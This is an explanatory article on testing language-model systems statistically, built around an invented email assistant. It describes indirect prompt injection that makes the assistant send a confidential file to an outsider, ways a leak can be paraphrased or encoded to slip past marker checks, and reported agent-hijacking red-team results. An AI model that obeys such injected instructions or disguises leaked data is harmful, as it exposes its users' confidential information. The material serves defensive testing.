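# Testing probabilistic language model behaviour: fixed assertions, statistical assertions and automated adversarial evaluation

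## What varies when a language model is tested

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text. Chatbots, coding tools and office assistants run on these models, and a company has to check that such a product does its job and avoids certain harms before releasing it. The standard way to test software is to supply an input, write down what a correct output looks like, run the program and compare. One run is enough for conventional software because it is deterministic, meaning that the same input gives the same output until somebody changes the code.

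A language model can answer the same input differently each time. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) compares this to a flaky test, which passes in one run and fails in the next although nobody has changed the system. Engineers try to remove flakiness from ordinary software, but much of the variation in a language model comes from the way it generates text, and writing the test more carefully won't remove it.

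Security adds a separate difficulty because an attacker, unlike most users, who type ordinary requests, looks for an input that breaks the product, and the tester may never have thought of that input.

### How a model picks its words

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next position.

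A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the formula, in which y_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature:

P(i) = exp(y_i / T) / Σ_j exp(y_j / T)

Temperature changes the gaps between candidate tokens' probabilities but not their order. At temperature 1, three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5, the highest probability rises to about 87% and the lowest falls below 2%. At temperature 2, the probabilities are closer together, at about 51%, 31% and 19%.

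At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips random sampling and takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. In theory this removes all randomness, so many testers set the temperature to zero.

### Why temperature zero does not settle the matter

In practice, outputs still vary even when the temperature is zero and the random seed is fixed. Atil and colleagues ran five models on eight multiple-choice tasks ten times under these settings. On some tasks, a model's accuracy differed by up to 15% between its best and worst runs. On 100 college mathematics questions, GPT-4o did not produce ten identical texts for any question, and it gave the same answer all ten times for only half of them. Longer outputs varied more than shorter ones.

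Those models are old now, but newer ones vary too. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, sent 20 harmless prompts to two newer Anthropic models, ten times each at temperature zero. The outputs matched exactly in 98.5% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The sample is small and is weak evidence of how either model would respond to an attack, but it shows that a hosted model at temperature zero can't be assumed to give the same output every time.

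*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) gives the best account of the cause. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 gives 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Because of this rounding, the result of a long sum can vary slightly with the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab reports that the calculation in question does not depend on which of a graphics processor's many parallel cores finishes first, and that the same batch of requests gives the same numbers every time. It therefore rejects the popular explanation that results vary because of rounding combined with the unpredictable order in which the cores finish.

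The same prompt can produce different outputs depending on how busy the server is. A provider processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently for a large batch than for a small one, which changes the last digits of the token scores. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one is chosen. Since every later token depends on the earlier ones, the rest of the answer may then differ too.

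Thinking Machines Lab measured the size of the effect by asking Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The runs produced 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 runs began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the texts diverged further after that. With software rewritten so that batch size no longer affected the sums, all 1,000 texts were identical. The deterministic software was slower in a separate test on a smaller model, where an improved version took 42 seconds and the standard software took 26.

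A company that runs its own model can accept that trade-off. A customer of a hosted model usually can't, and may not even be able to set the temperature to zero. Google tells developers to remove the setting from their requests, because Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores it and future models will return an error. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* repeats the instruction. Anthropic rejects any non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. *Wrong and More Confident*, a 2026 field experiment in which models sat a graduate economics exam, had the same problem, because OpenAI's reasoning models reject the setting and DeepSeek's accepts it but ignores it.

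Temperature zero may also be the wrong setting to test. If customers will use the product at the default temperature, a run at temperature zero tests a configuration that none of them will use. An unwanted answer with a probability of 2% at the default temperature may never appear at temperature zero, though one customer in fifty will receive it. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, describes a true-or-false example from the researcher Miller in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 moved the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4 and tripled the variance of the estimate. It is safer to test with the settings that the product will ship with and to treat the variation as part of what the test measures.

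### Tests, judges and the failures they look for

A test consists of an input, a run and a verdict. The run executes the system under test, which is the model together with its prompt, tools, filters and settings. If any of these changes, earlier results may no longer hold.

A test's verdict depends on an assertion, a claim about the output that can turn out false. To check a fixed assertion, the tester runs a set input once and passes or fails the output by a rule written in advance, such as that the reply contains no bank account number. A statistical assertion is a claim that the output meets a requirement with at least a stated probability, and the tester judges it from repeated runs. Testers need this second form because, as Huo and colleagues point out, correctness in systems of this kind is often a property of the whole spread of outputs, and several different answers to one question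 may all be acceptable.

A judge decides whether an output counts as a failure. The judge may be a simple rule, another language model or a person, and all three make mistakes.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. It works because a language model receives instructions and other content as one stream of text, with no reliable way to tell them apart. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the conversation. In an indirect injection, the text is in content the model reads while working, such as a web page or an email, and the user may never see it.

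A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse, such as a request for instructions to make a weapon. The user is usually the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in an indirect injection. The action that an injection attacker wants, such as sending an email, may be one that the model routinely performs for legitimate reasons, so training it to refuse dangerous requests does little by itself against injection.

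A privacy leak is an output that reveals protected information to someone not entitled to it. The information can come from the training data, since a model can memorise passages, including names and addresses, and reproduce them later. It can also come from the context, which is the text the model is given for a particular task, such as a customer's file or a confidential instruction. The same attack can be called an injection or jailbreak for its method and a privacy leak for the harm it causes.

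### An invented example: the email assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant, built on a language model, that can read an inbox and send mail. The example and its numbers are invented. The assistant can also access a confidential file, in which the testers have planted a marker, a random string of characters that occurs nowhere else. The marker must never leave the organisation.

In one indirect prompt injection, an outsider sends an employee an email that instructs the assistant to send the file's contents to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads this email along with the rest. Usually it only writes the summary, but occasionally it also sends the file, leaking information from its context.

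The marker lets testers check for leaks easily by searching all outgoing mail for the string, although this would miss a paraphrase of the file. They have to search the mail as well as the summary on the employee's screen, because the summary may look normal after a leak. Huo and colleagues make the same point about agents, their word for systems that act through tools. They say many failures show up only in the trajectory, the record of the steps the system took.

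### Two unknowns

A tester of the email assistant does not know what range of outputs a given email can produce or which emails will arrive.

Repeating a test helps show the range of outputs for a single input. By running the assistant on the same injected email 500 times, a tester can get a fairly clear picture of its behaviour on that email, but learns almost nothing about its behaviour on a differently worded one. To learn about other wordings, the tester needs more and better emails.

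A sample of queries may be enough to represent everyday traffic, since a company can collect queries during a trial and expect later customers to ask similar things. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses one probability distribution for the queries and another for the outputs that each query can produce. Its forecasts assume that the queries in the evaluation and those after release come from the same distribution.

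An attacker has no reason to follow that assumption. If one wording succeeds on 2% of attempts and another on 40%, an attacker who knows both will send the second, even if such wordings are rare among the emails a tester would collect. A model can therefore do well on average over ordinary emails and still fail often on the worst one. Huo and colleagues note that testing resistance to prompt injection requires adversarial inputs, which are hard to construct systematically.

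### Elicitation probability and repeated attempts

The behaviour of the system on a single input comes down to one number. Jones and colleagues call it the elicitation probability: the probability that one sampled output for a given input shows the unwanted behaviour. If B(o) equals 1 when output o shows the behaviour and 0 when it does not, then for an input x

p(x) = Pr[B(o) = 1], with o drawn from the outputs that the system can produce for x.

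The direct way to estimate p is to sample many outputs and calculate the share that fail. A single output either passes or fails, so it cannot show where p lies between 0 and 1, and low values are easy to miss. Jones and colleagues found many queries with elicitation probabilities above zero but below 1%, including jailbreak prompts that seemed ineffective because the model refused them nearly every time.

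Small probabilities grow with repetition. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all k of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. At least one success is the only alternative, so

at-least-once rate = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Let the injected email succeed on 2% of attempts. A single run of the test then passes 98% of the time, and a tester who stops there will very probably report that the assistant is safe against this email. The attacker gets more than one try:

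| Attempts (k) | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 228 | 99% |

An attacker who sends the same message once to each of 100 employees, all using the same assistant, gets as many attempts as one who sends it to a single employee 100 times. One success is enough, because the company cannot retrieve the file after it leaks.

When the attempts use different inputs, each with its own elicitation probability p_i, the formula becomes 1 − ∏(1 − p_i), which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk. It reduces to the simpler formula when all the p_i are equal.

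Both versions assume that attempts are independent once p is given, an assumption Monteuuis and colleagues state explicitly in their own model of repeated attacks. It would fail if the company blocked a sender after the first suspicious message, because later attempts would be less likely to succeed than the formula implies. It would also fail if the system were deterministic, because the hundredth attempt with an identical input would give the same result as the first.

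A subtler mistake is to put an average into the formula. Suppose half the emails in a collection of injected emails succeed on 4% of attempts and the other half never succeed, so the average is again 2%. An attacker who sends a different, randomly chosen email each time has an 87% chance of at least one leak after 100 attempts, which matches the formula. An attacker who picks one email at random and sends it 100 times has a 49% chance, because half the emails never work. A tester therefore needs to know which emails the successes came from before converting a per-attempt rate into an at-least-once rate.

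## Writing fixed pass-or-fail tests and knowing what they miss

Fixed assertions are the natural first tests for the email assistant because they are easy to run and give a clear pass or fail. The tester puts a known email in the inbox, asks for a summary and checks the response against a rule written in advance. How much the tester can learn from a pass depends on that rule.

### Five kinds of rule

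An exact match compares the output with a stored string, character by character. It suits outputs that have only one right form, such as a yes-or-no label or a date in a standard format. It is nearly useless for a summary, because two good summaries of the same inbox rarely use exactly the same words.

A pattern match checks the output for text of a certain shape. For example, a rule against bank account numbers might flag any run of eight digits. A pass shows that the output contains no such run. But the test would miss an account number spelled out in words, and it would fail an output that contained a harmless eight-digit order number.

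Schema validation checks the structure of the model's output against a schema, which lists the required fields and the type of value each one holds. Many products need the output in a set layout so that other software can read it. If the assistant has to label every email with a sender, a subject and a priority from 1 to 3, the check catches a missing subject or a priority of "urgent", but it can't show whether a priority of 2 is correct.

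A tool-call check examines which tool the assistant called and with what arguments. For the injected email, the obvious rule is that a request for a summary must never lead to a call to the send function. This is a better security test than any rule applied to the summary. Huo and colleagues want testers to extend such checks to the whole trajectory and to the state the system leaves behind, such as files written or database entries changed. They add that developers often inspect these records while debugging but rarely turn what they look for into automated tests.

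The search for a planted marker passes if the marker is absent from outgoing mail. Finding it there is close to proof that text from the confidential file got out, but not finding it is much weaker evidence that nothing did.

### Where fixed tests are the right tool

Much of a language model product is ordinary code. The code around the model, called the harness, reads the model's output, carries out tool calls and blocks forbidden actions. Given the same model output and starting state, the harness should do the same thing every time, so fixed tests work as well on it as on any other software.

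To test the harness alone, a tester can replace the model with a mock, which returns a scripted reply. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) combines mocks with recorded traces of each run and automated assertions. For the email assistant, the tester would script the mock to return a request to send the confidential file to an outside address, then assert that the permission check refuses it. This test does not depend on whether any particular email would fool the real model. If the check blocks every outside recipient, it also protects against email wordings that nobody has thought of.

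A block on an action has to cover every route to that action, so each route needs its own test. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reviewed 157 open-source agent projects and found that 152 offered overlapping routes to similar powers, so a control on one route might not cover another. For example, an assistant that can't email a file to an outsider may still be able to upload it through a web request.

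Developers leave much of this easy work undone. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined the test suites of ten large open-source agent systems, focusing on the harness code that depends on model output. On average, the tests ran only 44% of those lines, from 5% for RD-Agent to 93% for Kimi Code. Coverage was generally better where the code had an explicit schema or a small set of possible values to handle. When the researchers inserted artificial bugs into this code, the existing tests caught an average of 33.6%. A test generator built for the study also found 122 bugs unrelated to model randomness in the latest versions of these systems, and developers had confirmed 69 of them by the time the paper was submitted.

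Fixed tests also suit known attacks. After the company finds an injected email that works and repairs the assistant, it should keep that email in the test suite. If the attack succeeds again after an update, the repair has failed.

### CheckList and the behavioural test suite

A model can give bad answers even when the harness works perfectly. Test suites that check a language model one skill at a time go back to CheckList, a method and software tool that *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted from software engineering. CheckList is a black-box method, so it needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

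The tester draws up a grid. Each row is a capability, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and each column is a type of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as swapping one city for another in a complaint about an airline, and expects the same result.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding an insult to the complaint should not make the model rate it as more positive.

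Templates with blanks to fill in turn one sentence into hundreds of examples.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on commercial services that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. On simple negated sentences such as "The food is not poor", Google's service failed 54.2% of the time, Amazon's 29.4% and Microsoft's 18.8%. When the negation came at the end of the sentence, all three failed on at least 90% of examples. Microsoft's team had already tested and repaired its product many times, but found many unknown bugs in a session of about five hours. In a separate study, 18 people each spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those given the list of capabilities and the templates found an average of 6.2 bugs that they rated worth fixing, while those given neither found 2.2.

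The services date from 2019, so the percentages don't describe today's models, but the grid is still a good way to notice what a test suite has left out. Each failure rate is the share of different inputs that fail, so it does not estimate the elicitation probability of any one input. Ribeiro and colleagues also say that CheckList can't be used directly for worst-case security problems. It does cover fairness, but they warn that a pass shows only that models are "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

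### Checking a relation when there is no single right answer

Invariance and directional tests come from the older idea of metamorphic testing, which T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed in a 1998 technical report, available online as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020). It is for programs whose correct output is hard to state in advance. The tester runs the program on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) gives the example of a program that squares a number, which must return the same result for x and −x.

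Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a metamorphic relation as an implication, where f is the system under test:

R_i(x_1, …, x_n) ⇒ R_o(f(x_1), …, f(x_n))

If the inputs stand in relation R_i, the outputs must stand in relation R_o. In one test, R_i was "x_2 is a paraphrase of x_1" and R_o was "the answers are the same". Asked whether one sentence followed from another, GPT-4 answered "neutral" for the original and "entailment" for the paraphrase. At least one answer had to be wrong, so the test could report a fault without showing which one.

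A tester could run the email assistant on an ordinary inbox and then on the same inbox with the injected email added. The list of outgoing messages should be the same in both runs, although the summaries will differ, as they should. The tester doesn't need to write a reference summary for either inbox.

Cho and colleagues applied 36 relations to three models in about 560,000 tests, and 18% of the tests reported a failure. They checked more than 900 of these reports by hand and judged about 62% to be real faults. Most of the false alarms came from faulty changes to the input, such as a deliberate misspelling that turned "capital" into "apitpul" and made the question hard for anyone to read.

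The method also misses faults when the model makes the same mistake twice. In about 27% of the tests, the relation held even though the model's answer to the original input was wrong. For example, an assistant that leaks the file in response to two different wordings passes a test that only requires both wordings to have the same effect. About 11% of the tests reported a failure even though the answer to the original input was correct according to its label, so it is worth checking both relations and labelled answers. Terragni recommends starting with five to ten relations specific to the product and tracking whether their failure rate changes when the model or the prompt changes.

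### One run samples one output

If the tester applies any of these rules to a single run, the test will almost always miss the injected email that succeeds on 2% of attempts, however good the rule is.

Many software teams make this worse by rerunning a flaky test when it fails and accepting a pass. Under that policy, the email test fails only if both runs leak the file, which happens with probability 0.02 × 0.02, or once in 2,500 builds. Rerunning filters out failures caused by ordinary flakiness, but here it also discards evidence of a real leak.

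Cho and colleagues offer some evidence that single runs are more reliable than this suggests. They ran each of the 99,099 failed tests nine more times. Of these tests, 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs, including 28% that failed in all ten, and the researchers conclude that flakiness is not a major concern. That conclusion is fair for failures that the first run caught. But to save computation they did not rerun the tests that had passed, and a test that rarely fails would usually have passed the first time. The experiment therefore can't show how many intermittent failures a single run misses.

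In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), first published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which includes an experiment on how repeating an attack affects its chance of success. The experiment used AgentDojo, a public test framework that simulates an agent working in four settings: an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack and banking. In each test, the agent has a legitimate task from its user and encounters an indirect prompt injection that instructs it to carry out a malicious one. The model was the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024, one of the best at resisting such attacks at the time. Anthropic has long since replaced it, so the percentages do not describe current products.

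CAISI chose five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to an untrusted recipient to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each attack and 80% with 25 attempts. If every attack had had an independent 57% chance on each attempt, nearly all of them would have succeeded within 25 attempts. The average reached only 80% because the chances were very uneven, and CAISI reports that some tasks succeeded far more often than others. Tasks with low success rates can still be serious risks. Stealing a large amount of data succeeded less often than average but would do far more harm than sending a harmless email.

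### The tester's inputs are fixed and the attacker's are not

Running the same email 25,000 times still tests only one wording. A fixed test suite covers only attacks that its writers knew about at the time, and developers can fix a product until it passes every test without making it much safer against other attacks.

CAISI's experiment shows how much a fixed set of attacks can miss. The new Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the existing attacks much better than its predecessor had, so a tester who used only those attacks would have recorded clear progress. CAISI then worked with red teamers (people who attack a system to test it) from the UK AI Security Institute. They developed new attacks against this model using a random subset of the user tasks in the workspace setting, then tested them on other user tasks they had held back. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the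 strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time.

Holding back some of the tasks rules out that the team had merely found a trick for the tasks it practised on. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings. An attacker who knows which model a product runs on might therefore succeed without knowing much else about the product.

The model did not change between the two measurements, so the rise from 11% to 81% came only from a better choice of attack. That rise is much larger than the one from 57% to 80% that came from repetition. The results suggest that a tester with a limited budget should not spend all of it on repeating old attacks, though they don't prove that the choice of attack always matters more, because the two comparisons used different sets of tasks. An adaptive attack, revised repeatedly in response to the system's output, might exceed the 81% that one team achieved.

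### A rule checks the form of an output

The test can pass even when the tester has the right email and runs it often enough for the assistant to leak the file, because the marker search looks for only one string. The assistant might describe the file's contents in its own words, translate them or leave out the line that contains the marker. It might also encode the text in a way that lets the recipient recover every word, or copy the file almost verbatim but change one character of the marker.

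Adding patterns helps a little, but each one catches only the disguises the tester thought of, so it is usually better to check the action. A rule that the assistant must not send anything to an outside address while summarising mail catches plain, paraphrased and encoded messages alike, because the rule doesn't depend on the text. This works only where the action is forbidden. If the employee has asked the assistant to reply to an outsider, sending mail is legitimate, and a person or an automated grader has to judge whether the reply reveals too much.

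Testers can give that judgement to another language model, which can recognise a paraphrase, but the model can make its own errors and the fixed rules are still needed. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes an internal marketing assistant whose releases had to pass a set of automatic checks. On a sample of 60 cases, a model acting as judge agreed with those checks only slightly more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). The checks had caught slow responses and requests sent to the wrong component, which can't be seen in the text of a reply. The judge caught poor content that the structural checks had passed. This is one system described by its own developer, but the pattern is unsurprising and is a good reason to keep both the checks and the judge.

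### What a deterministic model would cure

Suppose the company removes the randomness by running the assistant on deterministic software like that of Thinking Machines Lab. Every input then has exactly one output, so its elicitation probability is either 0 or 1. A failure seen once will recur whenever the tester repeats the input, which makes it much easier to find the cause and confirm a repair. One run is also enough to establish what happens for that exact input, though not for others.

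But the exact input rarely recurs. The model reads the injected email together with the rest of the morning's mail, the date and the employee's request, and a change in any of these can change the output. The test result therefore still depends on which input the tester chooses, even though the output for each input is fixed. If the deterministic assistant leaks the file for 20 of 1,000 different inboxes that all contain the same injected email, a tester who tries one of them at random has a 98% chance of seeing a pass.

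Making the system deterministic may even help an attacker. A message with a 2% success rate usually fails when the system samples at random. But if the system is deterministic, an attacker who finds a version that works and can reproduce the whole input will succeed every time.

Making a test deterministic also doesn't fix a weak rule. If the assistant leaks a paraphrase of the file, the marker search will miss it every time.

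### What developers do in practice

There is little evidence about how people test these systems in everyday work. In *Testing the Untestable?*, Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues (2025) analysed 99 individual reports from 21 student teams, each of which had built and deployed an application based on a language model. The teams most often explored the system by hand with a goal in mind, and next most often tried things without a plan. Fewer used scripted test cases or automated tests of single components, and fewer still used automated tests of whether the components worked together. Some teams wrote checks on the structure and format of a reply instead of its exact content, which is a sensible use of fixed assertions.

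The students were in the third year of one university course and wrote the reports for a grade. The researchers used ChatGPT to pick out and label passages, though two of them reviewed every label. The study shows how beginners cope with unpredictable output, but it can't establish what professionals do.

Studies of professionals also find a lot of manual testing. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024) drew on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses at Microsoft. According to *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), it found that teams spent 76.6% of their testing effort on manual tests. Van der Maden and colleagues also interviewed 19 practitioners in 2025, who described methods ranging from informal "vibe checks" to systematic evaluation. They defend the informal methods as a necessary adaptation to output that is hard to score. That is reasonable for judging the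 tone of a summary, but informal checks are a poor way to look for a leak that happens on 2% of runs, because someone who reads the results of 50 runs has a 36% chance of seeing no leak.

Few of the automated tests that developers write address security. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only about 7–8% of tests addressed security, performance, privacy or similar requirements. Dai and colleagues found that projects mostly checked basic functions and restricted risky actions, and rarely tested for hostile input or for failures across several tool calls. They looked only at public code, so they could not count any private tests that companies run.

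## Replacing a single run with a statistical assertion

Running the email assistant 50 times without seeing a leak gives some evidence about how often it leaks, but a plain pass doesn't show how much. A statistical assertion quantifies that evidence.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a paper about a testing tool of the same name, writes such an assertion as follows:

Pr[the output meets the requirement] ≥ θ

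Here θ (theta) is the lowest pass rate that the tester will accept, and it should depend on the harm a failure would do. If the assistant gives an email the wrong priority, the employee can still read it, so a θ of 0.85 may be enough. The company might accept a leak of the confidential file in no more than one run in 1,000, which is a θ of 0.999.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose θ and the acceptable error rates, meaning how often the test may fail a good system and how often it may pass a bad one. These choices determine n, the number of runs.
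2. Run the system n times, restoring the inbox and any stored memory before each run, and judge every output.
3. Calculate the share of runs that passed and an interval around it that probably contains the true pass rate.
4. Return a pass if the whole interval is at or above θ, a fail if the whole interval is below θ, and "inconclusive" if θ lies inside it.

The third verdict, inconclusive, keeps a tester from reading too much into a small sample. Bhardwaj's tool lets a release go ahead after a pass, blocks it after a fail and sends an inconclusive result to a person. That is reasonable for the priority labels. For leaks, the company should hold the release after an inconclusive result until it has more runs, because the test has not yet ruled out the leak rate the company was worried about.

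The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the pass rate stays constant. Bhardwaj lists several ways these assumptions can fail, such as a provider returning a stored reply to an identical request or updating the model halfway through the test. One of his remedies is to vary the temperature between runs, but that changes the system under test. The interval also assumes that every verdict is correct, so if the judge misses leaks, the measured pass rate will be too high however many runs there are.

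### Choosing an interval

If k of n runs pass, the observed pass rate is p̂ = k/n, and the true rate p is unknown. If the tester repeated the whole test many times and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain p.

The textbook 95% confidence interval, p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is a poor choice here. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed that its actual coverage varies erratically, even in large samples. When the true rate of an event is 0.5%, the interval contains that rate 94.5% of the time with 591 trials but only 79.2% of the time with 592. If every run passes, the square root is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, even though passing every run does not prove that the system never fails.

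Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, avoids this. It keeps every value of p that satisfies |p̂ − p| ≤ z √(p(1 − p)/n), where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The difference from the textbook formula is that the expected error depends on the candidate value p and not on the observed rate. Solving for p gives the two ends of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called exact, is calculated directly from the probability of each possible number of passes. Its lower end is the pass rate at which k or more passes would happen 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would happen 2.5% of the time. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is wider as a result. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) derives formulas for the extra width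 and the extra sample size. Agresti and Coull (1998) found in *Approximate is better than “exact” for interval estimation of binomial proportions* that exact intervals tend to contain the true rate more often than their stated confidence level, while the coverage of Wilson's interval stays close to that level even in very small samples.

Bhardwaj works through an agent that passes 90% of its runs when θ is 0.85. The bounds he prints are slightly off, and recalculating them gives:

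| Runs | Passes | Wilson interval | Exact interval | Verdict at θ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 0.786 to 0.957 | 0.782 to 0.967 | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 | 0.826 to 0.945 | 0.824 to 0.951 | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 | 0.851 to 0.934 | 0.8498 to 0.938 | Pass with Wilson, inconclusive with exact |

A result of 45 passes out of 50 does not show that a model meets a requirement of 85%, because it is compatible with a true rate of 79%. At 200 runs with the same 90% pass rate, the verdict depends on which interval the tester uses, so the tester should choose one before seeing the results. The difference between the intervals is small, and 189 passes out of 210 would meet the requirement under either.

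For ordinary quality requirements, Wilson's interval is the better default. Brown and colleagues recommend it, or a similar interval, for samples of up to 40. For larger samples, they prefer a simpler formula from Agresti and Coull that gives nearly the same answer. They do not recommend the exact interval, but they report that the coverage of Wilson's interval drops sharply when the true rate is very close to 0 or 1. Rare leaks have a true rate very close to 0, which is a good reason to accept the extra width of the exact interval when testing for them.

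The table can also overstate what 200 runs achieve. If the true pass rate is exactly 90%, a 200-run test with Wilson's interval passes only about 56% of the time, because it needs at least 180 passing runs and often gets fewer by chance. Passing nine times out of ten takes about 470 runs. This requirement grows quickly as the true rate approaches θ, and if the true rate equals θ, the result will stay inconclusive at almost any number of runs.

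### When no run fails

In a security test, the tester hopes to see no failures. Liang (2026), in *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems*, proposes "zero critical safety failures" as a typical condition for release, but warns that a clean test suite does not prove that the probability of failure is zero. The strength of the evidence from a clean suite depends on the number of runs.

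If the system fails with probability p, then n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The largest failure rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Fifty clean runs of the injected email show only that the assistant leaks on less than about 6% of attempts, so they don't rule out the 2% leak rate. Ruling that out takes 149 clean runs, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

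The rule of three gives a one-sided bound, because the tester only cares whether the failure rate is too high. The four-step procedure is stricter because it uses the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval for the pass rate, which leaves 2.5% on each side. Under that procedure, claiming a failure rate below 0.1% requires 3,688 runs without a failure using the exact interval, or 3,838 using Wilson's. Either convention is defensible, but testers should report which one they used.

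If the plan allows for one leak, the tester needs about 4,700 runs instead of 3,000 to support the same claim. The tester has to make that allowance in advance, because if they add runs after a leak until the numbers look acceptable, the result no longer supports the claim. One confirmed leak deserves an investigation regardless of the interval. For claimed rates much below 0.1%, direct counting requires too many runs, and testers have to estimate the rate indirectly.

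### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

A fixed number of runs wastes money when the result is clear early. If the first ten of 200 runs all fail, the other 190 are unnecessary.

If a tester recalculates the interval after every run and stops at the first pass, wrong passes will be more common than the stated error rate, because each check is another chance to pass by luck. The 50, 100 and 200 runs in the table have this problem if they are one test that the tester extended twice after disappointing results.

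Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which Bhardwaj adapts for agents, allows a look after every run without this penalty. The tester names two pass rates, one that is good enough and one that is too low, and keeps a running score of which fits the results better. Take 0.90 as good and 0.80 as bad. Let α = 0.05 be the accepted chance of failing a system whose true rate is 0.90, and β = 0.10 the accepted chance of passing one whose true rate is 0.80. The score starts at zero and changes with each run:

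- A pass adds ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.118.
- A failure adds ln(0.20/0.10) = +0.693.

The test passes when the score falls to ln(β/(1 − α)) = −2.25 and fails when it rises to ln((1 − β)/α) = 2.89. It passes after 20 straight passing runs or fails after five straight failing runs. Each failing run cancels almost six passing runs, so a system that fails once needs 25 passing runs to pass the test.

The expected number of runs is the average final score divided by the average change per run. If the true rate is 0.90, the score falls by 0.0367 per run on average and ends at about −1.99 on average, which takes about 54 runs. If the true rate is 0.80, it rises by 0.0444 per run and ends at about 2.38, which also takes about 54. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 102:

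n = [(1.645 √(0.90 × 0.10) + 1.28 √(0.80 × 0.20)) / 0.10]² ≈ 102

So the saving is a little under half. Bhardwaj gives 52, 34 and 109 for this example, but those figures do not follow from his formulas, one of which also has a sign error.

The test takes longer if the true rate lies between the two named rates, averaging about 80 runs when the true rate is near 0.855. Individual tests can take far more runs than average, so a tester needs to set a maximum, after which the verdict is inconclusive.

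A sequential pass is evidence for a true pass rate of 0.90 over one of 0.80, but it does not establish that the rate is at least 0.90. Twenty straight passes give a Wilson interval that starts at 0.839, which would be inconclusive against a θ of 0.85. For the email assistant, a tester could set the good leak rate at 0.1% and the bad one at 2%. With the same error rates, 118 clean runs would end the test with a pass, but they would support only the claim that the leak rate is below 2%. The tester should probably also set β below 0.10, since a one-in-ten chance of passing an assistant that leaks in 2% of runs is hard to defend.

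### What the AgentAssay experiment supports

Bhardwaj reports 7,605 runs of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in online shopping, customer support and code generation scenarios. The whole experiment cost $227. According to the paper, the sequential test stopped after 22 runs, 78% fewer than the 100 used by a fixed-size test.

The paper also claims that behavioural fingerprinting detected changes in 86% of cases where pass-or-fail testing detected none. A fingerprint reduces each run to 14 numbers that describe, for instance, which tools the agent used, how many steps it took and how long its answer was. A statistical test then compares the average fingerprints of two sets of runs. Finally, the paper claims a 100% saving for the complete system, which analyses recorded runs instead of making new ones.

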